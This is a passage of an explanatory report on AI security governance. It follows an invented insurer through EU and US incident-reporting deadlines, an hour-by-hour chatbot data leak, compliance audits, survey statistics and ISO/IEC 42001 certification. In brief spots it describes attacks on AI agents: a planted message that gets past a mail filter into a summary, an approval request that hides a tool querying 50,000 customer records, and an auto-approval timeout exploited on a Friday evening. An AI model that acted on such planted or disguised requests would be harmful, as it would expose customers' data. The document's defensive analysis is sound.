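Voluntary practices don't replace legally required reports, which depend on who is harmed, regardless of the cause. If the hypothetical insurer operates in the EU, two sets of reporting deadlines now apply to it.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the company must report a personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the affected people without undue delay. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, it must report a major technology incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of learning of it. It must then send an update within 72 hours of the first report and a final report within a month of the update. The AI Act's separate duty to report serious incidents applies to high-risk systems, so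 it wouldn't cover the chatbot.

In the US, insurers licensed by New York's financial regulator generally have 72 hours to report a cybersecurity incident, and every state has its own law on notifying people about stolen personal data. A federal law, CIRCIA, will require critical industries to report major incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. According to Mondaq's *CISA Announces New CIRCIA Town Halls Focused On "Scope And Burden"*, these duties bind companies only once CISA's final rule takes effect. In March 2026 CISA was still asking how to narrow the rule, so a company should check the rule's status before adding these deadlines to a policy.

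Suppliers' notice terms matter here, because the insurer can't report a breach that nobody has told it about.

### One incident, hour by hour

A fast response to an incident depends on permissions granted beforehand. Mondaq's *Frontier AI Models And Cybersecurity Readiness* reports that in the fastest cases in one large review, attackers went from first entry to stealing data in 72 minutes. Saul (2026), who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon's cloud business, advises companies to decide in advance what they can isolate without stopping their business. Japan's AI safety institute (AISI) warns that a company with poor visibility may shut down far more than it needs to.

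The consultancy RockCyber lists graded steps, from restricting some users to shutting down the model. Without asking anyone, the insurer's duty analyst can block one customer's login, switch off the chatbot's access to customer records, return it to the previous release, or replace it with a phone number.

Suppose release 4 of the chatbot introduces cached replies. It passes the release gate and a week-long trial with 5% of customers, but a coding mistake lets it show one customer's details to others in a cached reply.

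- **Tuesday, 9:00.** Release 4 goes to all customers, who receive about 250 replies an hour.
- **10:40.** A fixed check blocks a reply because it contains a policy number that doesn't belong to the logged-in customer. One such block is enough to alert the duty analyst.
- **10:52.** A customer phones to ask why the chatbot mentioned repairs to her kitchen ceiling. She has never made a claim.
- **11:00.** The analyst declares an incident and notes the time for the 72-hour deadline. She can't tell whether the cause is an attack, the model or a bug, so she switches off access to customer records.
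- **11:15.** The check blocks another reply. The chatbot no longer fetches records, but it is still reusing replies it wrote earlier.
- **11:25.** She copies the stored replies and the log to protected storage, then returns to release 3. The leak stops. If she had needed a meeting that ended two hours later, about nine more customers would have seen somebody else's details.
- **12:00.** The data protection officer, the head of customer service and a developer join her. They suspend the 30-day deletion of conversation text.
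- **14:00.** The log shows about 600 replies since 9:00. Of these, 14 were meant for a different customer. The check blocked three because they contained policy numbers, and the other 11 got through. Among the 1,050 replies from the trial week, the team finds one more that nobody had noticed.
- **15:00.** The log contains no hostile instructions, and the model did what the application asked. This is not a control incident, but it is a breach of personal data. A lawyer checks the thresholds for a major technology incident and records why this one falls below them.
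- **16:00.** One leaked reply mentions a customer's back injury, which she had typed into the chat. The insurer phones her the same day, writes to the others whose details leaked, and asks the recipients to delete what they saw.
- **Wednesday, 10:00.** Developers replay the recorded questions on a test copy, using invented customers, and reproduce the fault. They tie every stored reply to one login. They also extend the check to names and addresses, then confirm that it would have blocked all 14 replies.
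- **Thursday, 15:00.** The data protection officer reports to the regulator, 52 hours after the incident began to count.

The trial week did not reveal the fault because the fault depended on volume. The chatbot reused a reply only when two customers asked similar questions within a short time. The trial had a twentieth of the customers, so this happened about a twentieth as often per reply. Tuesday's rate of 2.3% misdirected replies therefore corresponds to about 0.12% during the trial, close to the one in 1,050 that the team found. The insurer adds a test to its release gate in which hundreds of simulated customers use the chatbot at once, and release 5 must pass it before going to the first 5% of customers.

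## How closely company policies follow the standards

The invented insurer now has rules for data, access, agents, servers, releases and incidents. Its board or a large client may ask how closely those rules follow a recognised standard. The answer is usually a percentage, but the same policy can score 55% or 22.5% depending on what the auditor counts.

### Auditing one policy

The auditor begins by splitting the standard into requirements that can each be checked with a yes or no. For instance, the Cloud Security Alliance's rule about yearly independent assessments becomes two requirements, one on independence and one on frequency. If a requirement doesn't apply, such as one about training data at a company that trains no models, the auditor removes it and records why.

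For each remaining requirement, the auditor asks whether the policy states it, whether records show that people or software carry it out, and whether a test shows that it works. The answers for five of the insurer's requirements might be:

| Requirement | Policy states it? | Records show it? | Test shows it works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claims model's programs have separate accounts | Yes | Yes, in the account list | Yes: the running program can't change a past claim |
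| The office assistant can't read restricted mail | Yes | Yes, the filter is switched on | No: a planted message turns up in a summary |
| The register lists every AI tool | Yes | Yes, the last review is on file | No: network logs show three tools that it lacks |
| Supervisors rehearse the agent's emergency stop | Yes | No | Not tested |
| Customers can contest a payment that the model suggested | No | No | Not tested |

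Suppose the full list has 40 requirements. The insurer's policy states 22 of them, records exist for 14 of those 22, and 9 of the 14 pass a test. The insurer can then correctly report that it follows 55%, 35% or 22.5% of the standard, depending on whether it counts the requirements that are stated, recorded or tested successfully.

The insurer still needs to write rules for eighteen requirements. Another eight have a rule but no records, so either nobody follows the rule or nobody records that they did. For five more, the insurer does what it promised but the control still fails, so the control itself needs fixing.

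The percentages also depend on how finely the auditor splits the standard. If she divided one of the nine working requirements into eight smaller ones that also worked, the last figure would rise from 22.5% to 34% (16 of 47) with no change in security. The insurer should therefore show the list of requirements along with the score, and report separately on the few whose failure would expose medical reports or cause improper payments.

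Testing takes longer than reading, so the auditor may want to test only a few controls. Five of the 14 recorded controls fail, but if she tested five at random, she would miss all the failures about 6% of the time. She should list any control that nobody tested as untested, not as working.

Two auditors should also reach the same result. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) criticises frameworks such as NIST's AI RMF for setting expectations without a mechanism that turns checkable evidence into reproducible ratings. The insurer can provide one by setting the test and pass mark for each requirement before the audit. For example, auditors are less likely to disagree about whether "the assistant summarises none of ten planted messages" than about whether "filtering is effective".

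### What companies publish

Outsiders can usually learn only what a policy states, and only for companies that publish something. Jiao, Afroogh and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and LLMs in Industry*, analysed documents from 160 companies in 14 sectors, partly by using software to find and group the most distinctive words. They replaced companies that had no guideline or statement with others, so the study can't show how many companies have a policy.

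Jiao and colleagues also define a policy broadly. Where a company had no official guideline, they accepted other pages on its website or press interviews with its managers. Their list includes an item headed "Apple Restricts Use of ChatGPT" and a page about a product from the lock maker Dormakaba that detects people following others through a door. An auditor could not compare either one with a standard. Counting words has a similar limit, because "we take privacy seriously" and "never paste a customer's records into a chat tool" would both count as mentions of privacy.

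For *Trust in AI* (2025), the British Standards Institution (BSI), which sells ISO/IEC 42001 certification, used software to analyse the annual reports of 123 companies. Governance and regulation dominated what the companies wrote about AI, and transparency featured twice as strongly as accountability. In BSI's separate survey of business leaders, only 24% said that their organisation had an AI governance programme. The survey and the reports cover different companies, so the contrast doesn't show that any one company exaggerates, but an annual report is weak evidence of what a company does.

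Published documents will always be incomplete, because some rules work better if outsiders don't know them. The fictional insurer might publish its principles for using AI, but it would be foolish to publish its agent's €200 payment limit, because dishonest claimants would then know exactly how much to ask for.

### How many companies have a policy

Surveys can include companies that don't publish their policies. IBM (2026) reports a study by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, of 602 organisations that had a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM, which sells security products, sponsored the study and analysed the results. *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026), an academic study, surveyed people who used ChatGPT at work, 103 in organisations with a policy on it and 121 in organisations without one.

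| Survey | Whom it sampled | Who had a policy or programme |
|---|---|---|
| BSI, August 2025 | Over 850 business leaders in eight countries | 24% had an AI governance programme |
| IBM, 2026 | 602 organisations that had suffered a data breach | 32% had an AI governance policy, and 33% were developing one |
| *Chat First, Worry Later* | 224 people who used ChatGPT at work | 46% worked in an organisation with a policy on ChatGPT |

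IBM's figures for policies come from Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), which examines the full report in detail. BSI's figure may be the lowest because a governance programme involves more than a policy. The 46% depends on what employees know, so a policy that staff have never heard of would count as no policy. That is a fair way to count rules that staff must follow themselves. None of the three samples represents companies in general. Jiao and colleagues quote an older McKinsey survey in which 21% of companies had a formal policy on generative AI.

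Changes over time are even harder to interpret. Between BSI's February and August 2025 surveys, the share of leaders who said that formal processes controlled AI use rose from 15% to 47%, and the share who said that nobody monitored employees' use rose from 10% to 24%. It would be odd for both to rise so much in six months. With the share who cited voluntary codes of practice, the figures add up to 44% in February and 105% in August, so some leaders must have given more than one answer in August. A change in the question or in the people who answered seems a likelier explanation than a large change in company practice.

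BSI's August survey found the same gap between rules and practice as the insurer's audit. Forty percent of leaders cited clear processes for using confidential data in AI training, but only 28% knew what data their business used to train or run its AI tools. A company can't show that it follows a rule about training data if nobody there knows what the data are.

There is even less evidence on which standard companies follow. In BSI's survey, 26% said their organisation was taking steps to align with ISO/IEC 42001. Those steps could be anything from buying the document to passing an audit. BSI audits companies against that standard, so its survey is a poor guide to how popular the others are.

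### IBM's study of breached companies

Unlike the other studies, IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) covers particular controls as well as policies. About one in five of the 602 organisations reported an attack on an AI model or application, and 92% of those that did lacked proper AI access controls. Across the whole sample, 40% used access controls on AI models and data.

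A year earlier, IBM (2025) reported that 13% of 600 breached organisations had suffered an attack on AI, and that 97% of those lacked AI access controls. Ponemon draws a new sample each year, so the rise from 13% to about 20% compares different samples of companies.

Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that 43% of security incidents involved shadow AI, and that this share had more than doubled. Part of the rise may come from counting differently, since IBM's 2025 figure was one in five organisations rather than a share of incidents. The 43% can be larger than the share of organisations that had an attack on their AI because an employee who pastes customer records into a chat site causes a shadow AI incident without anyone attacking a model.

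Emerging Europe also compares how many organisations used particular safeguards in the two years:

| Safeguard | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict approval before deploying AI | 45% | 38% |
| AI governance technology | 39% | 33% |
| Staff training on AI risks | 36% | 30% |
| Regular audits for unapproved AI | 34% | 29% |
| Red-teaming | 22% | 25% |

IBM's 2025 figure of 34% for audits covers only organisations that already had a policy. Since 37% had one, only about 13% of the whole sample ran such audits. If the 2026 figure has the same base, that share fell to about 9% (29% of 32%). In that case, only around 200 organisations answered each year, and the seven-point fall in approval processes could easily be due to chance. If all 600 answered, chance would be a less likely explanation.

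### What the breach figures imply

IBM's figures seem to allow a comparison between organisations with AI access controls and those without. For 1,000 organisations like those in the study, and assuming that both questions about access controls measured the same thing, the arithmetic is:

| | With AI access controls | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 400 | 600 |
| Suffered an attack on AI | 16 | 184 |
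| Share attacked | 4% | 31% |

Organisations without controls would then be almost eight times as likely to have suffered an attack on AI, but that doesn't prove that controls prevented the attacks.

The study includes only organisations that suffered some kind of breach, and this sampling alone could make useless AI access controls look helpful. Suppose 2% of all companies suffered an attack on AI each year, with or without controls. Suppose other breaches hit 4% of companies without controls and 8% of those with them, perhaps because larger companies have more controls and attract more attackers. Among breached companies, attacks on AI would then account for 33% of cases without controls (2 in 6) and 20% with them (2 in 10). The sampling probably doesn't explain the whole gap in the study, because getting the second figure down to 4% would require other breaches to hit 48% of companies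 with controls.

Respondents also judged their controls after any breach had happened. A security manager whose chatbot leaked customer records has probably read an investigator's list of everything that was missing, and is unlikely to call the controls "proper". A manager with no such breach has had no reason to look for gaps. If 60 of the 200 attacked organisations really had controls, instead of 16, then 14% of organisations with controls would have been attacked, compared with 25% of those without.

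The wording of the questions matters just as much. According to Emerging Europe, "proper" AI access controls include role-based access and multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. The 40% refers to access controls on AI models and data in general. A company whose staff log in to a chatbot with only a password might therefore count as having controls under the broader question but not under the stricter one. If only 15% of the sample met the stricter definition, the shares would be 11% with controls and 22% without.

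Companies that run no AI have no AI to control and none that can be attacked. Counting them among companies without controls creates a bias in the other direction, making that group look safer than it is.

Ponemon chose the study's organisations by judgement and thinks they lean towards those with mature security programmes, according to Emerging Europe. The governance answers are self-reported, and nobody tested whether organisations that declined to take part differed from those that did. The report estimates that identity and access management is associated with breaches costing about $226,000 less than average, but it examines each factor separately, so the saving may come from other habits of well-run companies.

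Access controls very probably reduce attacks on AI, since outsiders can't query an endpoint that rejects them. IBM's figures don't show by how much, so the invented insurer shouldn't use "eight times" to justify a budget. Better evidence would come from recording the controls at many companies, then counting attacks on AI at all of them, including those never breached.

IBM's findings on causes are more useful to the insurer. The most common causes were compromised connections, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%). The weaknesses were mostly in the systems around the model, as with McKinsey's Lilli. Attacks on the model itself were rarer but cost more, averaging $6.07 million for model inversion and $5.89 million for prompt injection.

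### What the standards leave out

A company could meet every requirement of a standard and still be open to attacks that the standard doesn't cover. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats to systems in which several agents work together. OWASP's list for agents had the highest coverage, at 65.3%, but no framework covered most of any of the nine threat categories. The weakest category was non-determinism, meaning that agents can respond to the same request in different ways. It averaged 1.23 on a three-point scale, below the minimum of 2 that Nguyen and colleagues expected.

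The 65.3% may overstate OWASP's coverage. If the scale runs from 1 to 3 and the percentage is the average score divided by 3, a framework that addressed none of the threats would still get 33%. OWASP's average would be 1.96, a little under halfway up the scale, which fits the finding that no framework covered most of any category.

The way Nguyen and colleagues built their list also lowers the frameworks' scores. They had a generative AI model draft about 1,700 candidate threats and explain how each differed from those that NIST and others had already documented for single models. An expert reviewed the drafts. A list that deliberately leaves out what NIST covers will make NIST's documents look incomplete. The low scores therefore show that the frameworks contain little about groups of agents, but don't measure how well the frameworks cover AI security as a whole.

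Individual entries on the list are still useful for finding gaps. In one, a request to approve "Schedule follow-up emails" hides five tools, one of which queries 50,000 customer records. In another, requests that nobody answers go through automatically after two hours, so an attacker submits one on a Friday evening. The insurer's permission sheet lists the payments that need a handler's approval but not what happens if no handler replies. It should add that the payment system refuses the payment after a set time.

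Real incidents make a fairer test than threats drafted by a model. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) uses cases from the AI Incident Database and research papers to look for threats missing from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The invented insurer could do the same on a small scale by going through the year's known cases, such as the malicious LiteLLM releases and the Copilot filter that stopped working, and checking which requirement of its chosen standard would have prevented each one. It would need to write its own rule for any case without a matching requirement.

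Other researchers object more to missing methods than to missing threats. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) argues that the EU AI Act, NIST's AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 require or encourage companies to assess risks but don't prescribe how. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) finds that ATLAS lacks an assessment workflow and that OWASP's Top 10 for language models has no method covering the whole life of a system. Both papers propose their own frameworks, which is a reason to stress gaps in the existing ones.

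The standards leave methods open on purpose. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026), the AI RMF's expectations are "intentionally outcome-oriented" so that each organisation can adapt its evidence and controls to its sector and risks. A 20-person architecture practice and a bank couldn't sensibly follow the same procedure. Detailed methods also age quickly, and a standard that prescribed the guardrail Sangfor deployed in March 2026 would have been out of date by June.

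Standards can reasonably leave methods open, but that doesn't excuse missing threats. A standard that requires limits on what each agent can do lets a company choose a payment limit, a list of tools or both. If a standard omits unanswered approval requests, the company has to think of the problem itself. Open methods also let two companies claim to meet the same outcome when one has tested its controls and the other has only written a paragraph. The insurer can keep the flexibility and avoid the vagueness by choosing its own methods and holding itself to them in the audit.

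### Counting certificates

Some companies pay an outsider to certify that they follow a standard. The best count of these certificates comes from the ISO Survey. *ISO Survey 2025* (2026), a summary by the worldwide accreditation body Global ACI, reports more than 3.28 million valid certificates at the end of 2025 across all the standards in the survey. The 2025 survey was the first to include ISO/IEC 42001. Three older standards, for quality, environmental management and workplace safety, account for about 2.95 million certificates, which leaves about 330,000 for ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 27001 and every other standard in the survey. ISO/IEC 27001 alone had 96,709 certificates at the end of 2024, according to GlobalSTD's *Information Security Management Systems 2024 Certificate Statistics* (2025).

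The survey counts only certificates from certification bodies accredited by a recognised organisation. The UK's accreditation service approved its first certification body for ISO/IEC 42001, BSI, in January 2026, according to the think tank CEPA. The 2025 count therefore cannot include certificates issued under the British scheme, and comparisons between countries will partly reflect when each scheme started.

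The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI registry is a weaker guide because it accepts suppliers' own assessments as well as outside audits. The number of entries therefore doesn't show how many suppliers an outsider has checked, and a buyer should look at which kind of assessment a supplier's entry contains.

### What a certificate shows

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is good evidence that rules exist and some evidence that people follow them, because certification auditors read records. It is weak evidence that the controls work, and CEPA points out that it doesn't guarantee accurate answers, freedom from bias or protection against misuse. The five controls that failed the insurer's audit tests could all pass a certification audit.

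Timing also limits what an annual audit can detect. The fault that let Copilot summarise labelled emails lasted about four weeks. An auditor who visited once a year on a random date would have had about an 8% chance of arriving during that time, and would have had to test that filter to notice the fault.

Two certificates show how much depends on the scope. Auditdata (2026), a Copenhagen company, received one in April that covers its use of AI to support software development, in consulting and in internal processes. It states that it doesn't authorise the labelling of products. A buyer would still have to ask whether it covers AI features inside the products. The certificate that AWS announced in November 2024 named four services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. AWS passed its first yearly check in November 2025 with no findings, but that result doesn't apply to services outside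 the scope.

The quality of the auditor matters too. In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems (ISO, 2025). Certificates issued before then, including AWS's first, came from auditors who didn't have that standard to follow. *IAF Mandatory Document 28 Drives Upload of Over 2.5 Million Certifications* (Johnston, 2025) describes CertSearch, a database where buyers can check whether a certificate is genuine and still valid. The database covers only accredited certificates and can alert users when a certificate's status changes.

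A certificate can still be worth the money. A small supplier may receive the same security questionnaire from dozens of customers, and one certificate can replace many of the answers. The yearly audits also give managers a deadline for work they would otherwise postpone. In a survey by BSI, which sells such validation, 54% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an outside organisation had validated them. Customers who think this way will ask for a certificate whether or not it makes the product safer.

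The legal value of following the standards is less dependable. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) says Colorado's original AI Act would have let companies defend themselves in court by showing that they followed ISO/IEC 42001 or NIST's AI RMF. Colorado repealed and replaced the law in 2026. European standards bodies published a separate standard for the EU's AI Act in July 2026, but following it will bring a presumption of compliance only once the Commission formally recognises it.

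If a supplier has a certificate, the invented insurer should ask it fewer questions about paperwork and more about tests. After checking that the certificate covers the product it wants, the insurer can ask when the supplier last tested three controls the insurer depends on, and what the results were. These could be the separation between customers, the deletion of prompts and the revocation of a stolen key. A supplier that has run those tests can usually answer within a day.
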